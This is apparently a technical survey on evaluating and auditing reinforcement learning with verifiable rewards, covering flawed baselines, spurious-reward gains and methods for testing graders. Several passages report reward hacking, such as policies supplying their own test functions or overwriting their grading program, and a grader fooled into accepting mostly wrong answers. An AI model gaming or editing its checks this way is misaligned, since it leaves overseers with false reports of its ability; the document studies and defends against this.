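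The last row of the table adds those recovered responses to the Math-Verify scores. The ranges reflect Zhou's finding that the second pass added at most 0.73 points before training. On this measure, CRISP left the 8B model's accuracy almost unchanged and may have slightly improved the 14B model's.

Using the same grader for every model in a comparison, as Zhou advises, makes the comparison fair only if that grader's error rates stay the same during training. It does prevent the error of comparing, say, 78.15% from one grader before training with 93.00% from another after it. But each row of the table uses a single grader, and the changes for the 8B model still range from +66 to −3 points.

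### Starting scores that were too low

An evaluation that scores the starting model too low makes any later improvement look larger. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, comparing each paper's score for the starting model with the official Qwen figures or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and several of the trained models scored below their starting model when it was evaluated correctly.

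They argue that better prompting and evaluation settings could have produced the same improvements without training. Their fixes include the right answer format, a better parser, the recommended sampling temperature, a sufficient token limit and a few worked examples in the prompt.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. In the standardised evaluation, the untrained model scored 64.3%. From that starting point, the gain would be about 6 points.

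This calculation mixes two evaluation set-ups, which is the main weakness of the critique. A better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score, and if it had added 15 points to both models' scores, the gain would be unchanged. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and didn't rerun the models, so their evidence shows that the reported gains are unreliable but doesn't show how large the real gains were. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model's score without worked examples to Qwen's official score with them, but argue that training should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

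#### What the criticised authors have published since

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reports that the random-reward results hold across several prompts. The team also found that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, more than any of the standard prompts did. This supports the critics' point that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt, and makes it hard to say which starting score is correct.

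Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledged that for some training problems the improvement may come mainly from correcting the model's output format. They attributed a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set to format, but maintained that training on some single problems yields improvements beyond format correction.

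*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which trains a model on its own confidence, now includes a run with random rewards for comparison.

#### Re-evaluating the trained models

The standardised scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). This study isn't fully independent of the critique, because Prabhu is an author of both. Unlike the critique, it tested the models before and after training with the same evaluation program, whose answer checker is similar to Math-Verify. The table gives its MATH-500 scores.

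| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | Qwen's own instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 and 83.9 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9 | 84.1 to 87.9 | – |

Reinforcement learning on correct answers improved the ordinary Qwen models by 12 to 22 points. This rules out the strongest version of the critique, that all gains in this kind of research are artefacts. But the 37.6-point gain Wang and colleagues reported is probably too large, because their starting score of 36.0% was well below the 51.7% measured here.

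Most of the models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason at length, showed no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR had solid gains across the benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 points reported on some tests for another of the models, Open-RS.

Small tests exaggerate these differences. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, changing only the random seed moved a model's score by up to 15 points. Changing the evaluation program left one model's score the same and moved another's by 4.5 points. The gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10 points above its starting model on the 2024 exam and about a point below it on the 2025 exam.

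A standardised evaluation can still underrate a model. One such evaluation gave the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B only 3.3% on MATH-500, compared with 57.5% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Poor formatting probably explains part of that gap, since a strict scorer in another experiment greatly underrated the same model's grade-school arithmetic.

Published scores can be too low as well as too high. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated trained models, using the same grader and number of attempts for each. An Open-RS model scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a reported 46.7%. A model from NVIDIA scored 6.4 points higher than reported on one benchmark and 8.7 points lower on another.

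### Why random rewards raised the score

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so a gain of 21.4 points needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards, and the reported gains changed as the work went through different versions:

| What earned the reward | Early figures | Figures in the critique | First version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
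| Correct answers | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| Correct answers to one problem | +21.4 | +24.4 | +26.0 |
| Wrong answers | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Any boxed answer | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |
| Nothing (random) | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |

The early figures are from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the paper's co-authors. Random rewards ranked last in those figures but well ahead of the format reward in the later ones, so a difference of a few points between two of these rewards means little.

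#### Format and prompting

Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score almost as much as training with random rewards did. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0 points. The model therefore already had much of the ability that training seemed to add.

The single problem that Wang and colleagues used for training supports the same conclusion. Its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. Before training, the model already answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. The model could nearly always set up the problem correctly, and the reference answer was slightly wrong, so training on it can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. Wang and colleagues also raised the score by 27.4 points without any reward, by training the model only to vary its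 word choices more.

According to the slides for *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding wrong answers produces gains partly because it also rewards correct formatting. An answer must be extracted before it can match anything. A few of the supposedly wrong answers were variants of the correct one that the extractor had mishandled.

However, a random reward is as likely to go to a response with a box as to one that lacks a box, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why random rewards would make boxes more common.

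#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues found that ratio clipping can make even random rewards strengthen a policy's existing habits. With the usual setting, an accepted rollout stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the limit at 0.06, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones.

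Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python-like code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with such code from 65% to over 90%, and responses with code were more often correct. Llama and OLMo models may have gained little because they had no common and useful habit for the same bias to strengthen.

When the team removed clipping, results varied more from run to run and showed little or no average gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true average update, and the model's accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, accuracy rose in one run and fell in another. They also ran GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, with no language model, and it drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

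In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that this bias explains the gains. They derive an upper limit on the bias and conclude that it is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. They argue that clipping instead makes the policy's outputs more predictable, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

In both accounts, clipping pushes the policy towards what it already tends to write. They differ over whether this raises the score. Oertell and colleagues' results make it hard to dismiss the algorithm's role, but they also show that this effect can lower the score as easily as raise it.

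#### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons why random rewards help Qwen2.5 but not Llama. Qwen2.5 may have memorised parts of the benchmark, and training brought the answers out, or it may have been so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped. If skill were the reason, random rewards should also help on new problems.

To test this, they built a generator of arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Only accurate rewards led to steady improvement on these problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

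Tu and colleagues found a similar contrast between old and new tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 80% of each problem, reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because AIME problems are much harder and 80% of an easy problem is often enough to guess the rest. The model's ability to complete the text of many MATH-500 problems is more convincing, since solving a problem doesn't require reproducing its exact wording.

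Memorised answers probably don't fully explain the gains, even for Qwen. Interconnects notes that the model stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions change, which suggests that it trained on close variants of the questions. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of the Qwen-Math models doesn't explain those gains as easily.

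#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that the starting model's accuracy matters most. A strong model produces fewer wrong rollouts, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage. This explains a small loss in a strong model better than it explains a 20-point gain.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. The test problems were newly generated, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

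| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the rollouts can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't using. The evidence is uneven, though. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain across 16 runs, so the other 15 gained almost nothing on average. A single run with random rewards can therefore be very misleading.

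Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer after `####`. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised a checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training on prompts that contain no problem can make the model more likely to work step by step and finish in the requested format, but it can't teach mathematics. Some of these gains may therefore come from the grader accepting a larger share of the model's correct answers, and regrading the untrained checkpoint with a more lenient grader would show how much.

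Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations depend on one another. Contamination and unused ability concern what a model can already produce, while clipping would explain why uninformative rewards bring it out. Under any of these explanations, a 20-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is no evidence that a new reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

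### Grading both checkpoints with both graders

A team can separate most of these effects by saving its evaluation responses and grading them more than once:

1. Generate responses from the model before and after training, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit.
2. Grade both sets with the training grader and with a separate evaluation grader that accepts more formats.
3. Report all four scores.
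4. Generate responses from the untrained model again, this time with a few worked examples or a clearer format instruction, and grade those too.

The table continues the example in which true accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. The training grader reads only boxed answers, and the evaluation grader accepts 98% of correct answers written in any of the usual formats.

| Model | Training grader | Evaluation grader |
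|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 58.8% |
| Before training, with examples of the format | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| After training | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The gain is 18.8 points under the training grader and 2.0 under the evaluation grader. The row with examples shows that a better prompt could have supplied 15 of the 18.8 points without training. For a fair comparison, the trained model should also get the prompt with examples, and the team should choose those examples using problems outside the test.

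If the training grader's score rises and the evaluation grader's doesn't, the policy may have learned the format, or it may be exploiting the training grader. The evaluation grader could also be wrong, as Math-Verify was on the shortened Qwen3 responses. Reading the responses on which the graders disagree will usually show which explanation is right. Two graders that share an extractor can miss the same answers, so they should use different extraction methods.

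It also helps to report how many responses had no extractable answer. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found 1,136 such responses from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 103 from a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning (RL). On the questions both models answered, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an accuracy of 12.5% and the RL-trained model 10.0%. The RL-trained model answered more often, which can raise a total score without any gain in knowledge.

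Regrading doesn't reduce the chance variation in the responses. With one response to each of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two models that each score near 60% is about 3 points if the two samples are independent, so a real gain of 2 points couldn't be reliably distinguished from no gain. Sampling several responses per problem and comparing the models problem by problem both reduce that error. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three random seeds and the same number of attempts for each model.

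Testing a new reward also requires a control run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Gupta and Joshi add a run that rewards only format, and a benchmark newer than the model's training data. Random-reward runs vary so much that the control needs several seeds.

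## Auditing a reward function before and during training

Testing the grader before training and checking a sample of its grades during the run can expose faults while there is still time to fix them. Comparing scores after training can also reveal that a gain came partly from grading errors, but this takes far more resources because the full training run has to finish first.

### Three tests before training

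A grader should accept its own reference answers. To check this, the team writes each answer in the format that the prompt requests, such as `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and runs it through the whole grader, including the extractor. If one fails, the team should repair the grader or remove the problem. For code, the team runs each reference solution against the problem's tests, on the training cluster and under a realistic load.

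Grading each reference answer against itself is an easy test to pass. It can't detect a wrong reference, and it often doesn't test the parser, because many graders accept identical strings before parsing them. It also helps to grade each reference against the reference for a different problem, which should nearly always fail. A grader that shortens every equation ending in `= 0` to `0` would accept many of these mismatched pairs.

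A **regression set** tests the reward function on a fixed list of responses with known verdicts, some equivalent to the reference answer and some nearly right. The table gives a few for the rectangle problem, whose answer is 1/2.

| End of the response | Expected verdict | Fault that a different verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{0.5}` | Accept | The grader compares only strings |
| `\boxed{0.5 \text{ m}^2}` | Accept | The extractor takes the exponent as the answer |
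| `\boxed{0.51}` | Reject | The numeric tolerance is too loose |
| `\boxed{17/12}, which is over 1/2.` | Reject | The extractor takes the last number |
| `\boxed{1/2 \text{ or } 1/3}` | Reject | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right value |
| `\boxed{}` | Reject | An empty answer passes |

Other references need their own near misses, such as 10,001 for 10,000, or an inequality copied from the question. Rewriting rules like Xin's can generate the equivalent answers automatically. Any answer that exposes a new bug should go on the list, and the whole list should be rerun after any change to the grader or its packages. Xin pinned the version of ANTLR, the software that Math-Verify's LaTeX parser runs on, because results differ between versions.

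Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested this approach on deliberately faulty graders. A math grader that accepted the first number in a response passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter numeric tolerance cut it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, a search through a fixed set of answer templates found a wrong answer that passed within two attempts, without access to the grader's code. Because the faults were deliberate, these figures don't show how common such faults are in real graders.

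Ray's tests also show why a regression set needs correct answers as well as wrong ones. A JSON validator accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but it could not parse any of them, so it would probably have failed on correct inputs in the same form too.

**An audit should grade real outputs of the starting model**, sampled with the same prompt, temperature and token limit as the training run. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) did this with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 52,964 math problems with images. The training grader required a line beginning with "Answer:" and gave the model a score of 3.5%. Regrading the same outputs by their meaning gave 43.4%. Fu had planned to train on problems the model rarely solved, but selecting them with the strict grader would have collected formatting failures instead of hard problems.

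The outputs may also contain exploits that the model learned earlier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### What to log

A reward of 0 has many possible causes, so the log needs enough detail to tell them apart and to grade the rollout again. A record for one rollout might look like this:

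```json
{
  "step": 240,
  "problem_id": "rectangle-017",
  "prompt": "Find the area of a rectangle ...",
  "response": "... The area is \\boxed{0.5}.",
  "truncated": false,
  "extracted": "0.5",
  "reference": "\\frac{1}{2}",
  "verdict": null,
  "error_code": "comparison_timeout",
  "reward": 0,
  "grader_version": "2026-11-03"
}
```

Here the extractor worked but the comparison timed out. Because the record stores the verdict separately from the reward, this timeout can be distinguished from a wrong answer even though the policy received an ordinary 0. With a hybrid grader, the record should also show whether the rules or the model accepted the answer.

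Verma recommends recording the versions of both the reward code and the parser, so that old logs remain interpretable after a change. If full logs would be too large, Verma suggests keeping every evaluation response and a sample of the training ones. That sample should be random. The team can also keep every rollout with an error code, but in a separate file, because mixing them into the sample would distort any rate calculated from the log.

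*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped rollouts beside the main score. Most dropped these failures without showing a count, and some included them in the score.

### Cross-grading a sample

Cross-grading means running two graders on the same rollouts and having people check some of the results. Disagreements deserve the most attention because at least one grader must be wrong, but some agreements need checking too, since both graders can be wrong.

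Suppose a team takes 2,000 rollouts, each from a different problem, and grades them with the training grader, A, and a second grader, B. People then check all 180 disagreements and a random 100 from each kind of agreement, without seeing either grader's verdict. The last two columns show the results scaled up to all 2,000 rollouts.

| Verdicts | Rollouts | Checked by hand | Correct among those checked | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
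|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,180 | 100 | 100 | 1,180 | 0 |
| Only B accepts | 150 | 150 | 138 | 138 | 12 |
| Only A accepts | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Both reject | 640 | 100 | 3 | 19 | 621 |
| Total | 2,000 | 380 | 247 | 1,343 | 657 |

Grader A accepted 1,180 + 6 = 1,186 of the estimated 1,343 correct rollouts and 24 of the 657 wrong ones, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1{,}186}{1{,}343} = 0.88 \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{24}{657} = 3.7\% \qquad J = 0.85$$

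The remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,620 agreements that nobody checked. The sample of 100 joint rejections contained 3 correct answers, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8.5% at 95% confidence. The sample of 100 joint acceptances contained no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

| Assumption about the agreements | Recall | False positive rate | J |
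|---|---|---|---|
| The same rates as in the samples | 0.88 | 3.7% | 0.85 |
| 1% of joint rejections are correct | 0.89 | 3.6% | 0.86 |
| 8.5% of joint rejections are correct | 0.86 | 3.9% | 0.82 |
| 3% of joint acceptances are wrong | 0.88 | 8.6% | 0.79 |

The recall is fairly certain, but the false positive rate could be more than twice the estimate. If 3% of the 1,180 joint acceptances were wrong, that would add 35 false positives to the 24 that the team found. Any further checks should therefore go to joint acceptances. If another 200 contained no errors, the upper limit on A's false positive rate would fall from 8.6% to about 5.4%.

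During training, the team can repeat the automatic checks often and the hand checks less often. Counting the rollouts that only A or only B accepts requires no human labels, and a sudden change in either count is a good reason to start reading rollouts. The first repeat should come early, since a policy can adapt to a loose tolerance within about 50 steps.

### How many rollouts to check

A team without a second grader can estimate one error rate at a time from a random sample. To measure a rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, it needs about

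$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

checks. Grader A rejected 790 rollouts, of which an estimated 157 were correct, so its false omission rate is about 20%. Measuring a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes 246 checks, and measuring it to within 2 points takes 1,537.

A simpler rule works for rare errors. If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. For example, if none of 300 randomly chosen accepted rollouts is wrong, then probably less than about 1% of all accepted rollouts are wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong rollouts that are accepted, can be higher. If 1% of the 1,210 rollouts that A accepted were wrong, A would have accepted 12 of about 657 wrong rollouts, a false positive rate of 1.8%.

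Both formulas assume independent checks, but grading errors cluster within problems. At the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, a team that checked whole groups of eight rollouts would need 4.7 times as many rollouts, or about 1,160 instead of 246. Taking one rollout from each problem avoids most of this increase.

A much smaller sample can still reveal widespread exploitation. If a fifth of the accepted rollouts are wrong, reading 20 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. But 20 correct rollouts in a row are still consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, so a sample this small can't replace a measurement of the error rate.

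### Errors that both graders miss

Two graders that share a parser will fail on the same notation. If the parser can't read intervals, both graders will reject every correct answer written as one, and a team that checks only the rollouts on which the graders disagree will miss these errors.

Even in the example, the graders' errors overlap. Grader B missed only 6 of the 1,186 correct answers that A accepted, or about one in 200. If B's errors were independent of A's, it would have missed less than one of the correct answers that A rejected, but the sample suggests that it missed 19.

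Xin reports human labels for 5,556 responses, chosen to include many on which four rule-based graders disagreed. On answers with units, the two graders that match strings were both 60.3% accurate, while the two that compare numbers were right every time. Checking one string matcher against the other would probably have missed most of those errors.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. By Kohli's formula, two models with the average correlation in this panel are worth about 1.4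 independent votes.

Some of these items are open to interpretation, and people should disagree less about math answers, but a unanimous panel is still weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's panel also did no better than its best member, so one strong model is a better choice for a second grading than a vote among several.

A second grader is most informative when it uses a different method from the first. If the training grader parses the extracted answer, the second can be a language model that reads the question and the whole response. For code, a longer test suite is usually a better second grader than a model that reads the program. Rajan cites a study in which a model judge identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

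### Why the training log is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that analysing the log cannot, in general, replace these checks. The proof applies to a grader that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. The log can contain every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

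They compare two possible situations in which the same grader gives the same verdicts. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Because the verdicts are the same, the training algorithm makes the same updates and produces the same log in both. An alarm calculated from that log would go off equally often in either situation, so it can't distinguish them.

By the same reasoning, even a team that knows some accepted responses are wrong can't be sure of identifying them from the log. It also follows that no correction based only on the log is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. This includes the common precaution of limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point.

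An audit supplies the missing information by determining whether an accepted response is correct. Knowledge of the task can also help supply it. For example, a rule that flags empty boxes is useful because its writer knows that an empty box can't be an answer. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can rule out some of the possibilities that their proofs rely on.

They also demonstrated the problem with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, a failure that the training reward alone would not have revealed.

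Moya and colleagues then added a correction that pushes the policy away from wrong responses found by audits, leaving out any part that would slow the growth in acceptance. Test responses were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a random quarter were. These are averages over five runs of one artificial task, and the audits made no mistakes. The method also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer, which isn't true of most math graders.

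The harm these errors do can depend on how common they are at the start of training. In simpler simulations by the same team, correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. This is another reason to measure, before training, what share of the starting model's accepted responses are wrong.

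### Using a limited number of audits

Audits let a team correct the rewards of the wrong rollouts they catch, as well as measure errors. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies which accepted rollouts to audit when a reliable check is too expensive to run on all of them. Its method starts with the groups that have the fewest accepted rollouts, because GRPO gives a false positive the largest advantage there.

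They tested the method on programming problems where the policy could cheat by supplying its own test function. At the start, the policy cheated in about a quarter of rollouts. With a budget of roughly a third of the accepted rollouts, the method brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order used about twice as many checks, and the policy still cheated in 36% to 52% of rollouts late in training.

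The new reward for a caught rollout also mattered. Suppose only one rollout in a group of eight passes, and it is wrong. Its advantage is +2.65. Changing its reward from 1 to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 makes the advantage −2.65, so training discourages the cheating. Li and colleagues found that when caught rollouts received 0, starting with the low-acceptance groups was no better than choosing groups at random.

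Audits chosen this way over-represent hard problems, so they are unsuitable for measuring error rates. They also become part of the reward, so the policy could learn to fool the auditing check. A team that corrects rewards should keep a separate random sample for measurement. Li and colleagues audited only accepted rollouts, so their method does not address false negatives. The best place to look for those is in groups where the grader accepted nothing.

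### Reading rollouts and recognising trouble

When a metric shifts, someone usually has to read the responses to find out what changed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited a large training run every one to three days. They looked for violations of rules that should always hold and for clusters of rollouts with identical scores. They also read the top-scoring sessions and confirmed their findings in the raw logs. Reading high-scoring responses is a good way to find exploits, but a random sample is also necessary because a widespread exploit may earn only an ordinary score.

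In Fu's project, a comparison with about 340 hand-read responses revealed that an apparent collapse was a parser bug. The extractor's errors also differed between training methods by up to 30 points, enough to reverse some of the rankings.

A language model can help read rollouts, especially if it sees many together. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which comparing ten rollouts at once raised a model's score for detecting exploits in code from 0.45 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model still missed most exploits that depended on the meaning of the code, so people should also read some of the rollouts.

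The table lists common warning signs. Each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, which is why the last column matters.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting false positives | Rollouts that only the training grader accepts |
| The format, language or length changes suddenly | The policy has found a feature that affects the verdict, or has learned the requested format | Error rates with and without the feature |
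| The same final answer appears on many unrelated problems | A constant answer passes | The most common extracted answers, and how often each passes |
| Parse errors become more frequent | The policy has adopted notation that the parser can't read | Error codes by type of answer |
| Timeouts rise on every kind of problem | The cluster is overloaded | Reference solutions rerun on the same machines |
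| The reward jumps between two steps | Someone changed the grader or the data, or an exploit is spreading | Version fields in the log, then the newly accepted rollouts |
| Attempts to edit the tests appear and then stop | The policy may try again later | File access, for the rest of the run |

The last row comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a policy could overwrite its grading program. Its early attempts failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

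A steadily rising reward does not show that training is working. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi also advise against using entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign that training is going well. Entropy can fall because the policy has become confident in correct reasoning or because it has settled on an exploit.

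### What to report about a grader

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on the problems their survey found. Its items on the grader would let a reader repeat the grading and judge how far to trust a result. The table lists the main grader items, each with what the team in the cross-grading example could write.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and configuration | The grader's name and version, the versions of its parser and symbolic algebra package, and the extraction rules in order |
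| Coverage | The share of rollouts with a verdict, with separate counts of timeouts, crashes and missing answers |
| Error rates on the policy's own outputs | Recall 0.88 (0.86 to 0.89) and false positive rate 3.7% (up to about 9%), from 380 hand checks on 2,000 rollouts |
| Change during training | The same measurements on the final policy |
| Kind of error | Which answer types the grader gets wrong, and whether the policy can trigger the error |
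| Resistance to exploitation | For a model grader, how often it accepts empty, meaningless and deceptive answers |
| Evaluation grader | The same details for the grader that produced the benchmark scores |

The second measurement is necessary because a grader's error rates can change as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They caution that researchers have not yet shown the same effect for graders with reference answers.

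The protocol also covers the training run. Authors should report the oracle reward alongside the training reward, and give results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one and for several random seeds. They should also say how they checked the reference answers, and release the verdicts and the grading code.

Releasing the responses as well would let other researchers apply a different grader without repeating the run. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rules could change a score by as much as 20.9 points. They recommend publishing the rollouts with the scoring rules and a list of everything the score left out.
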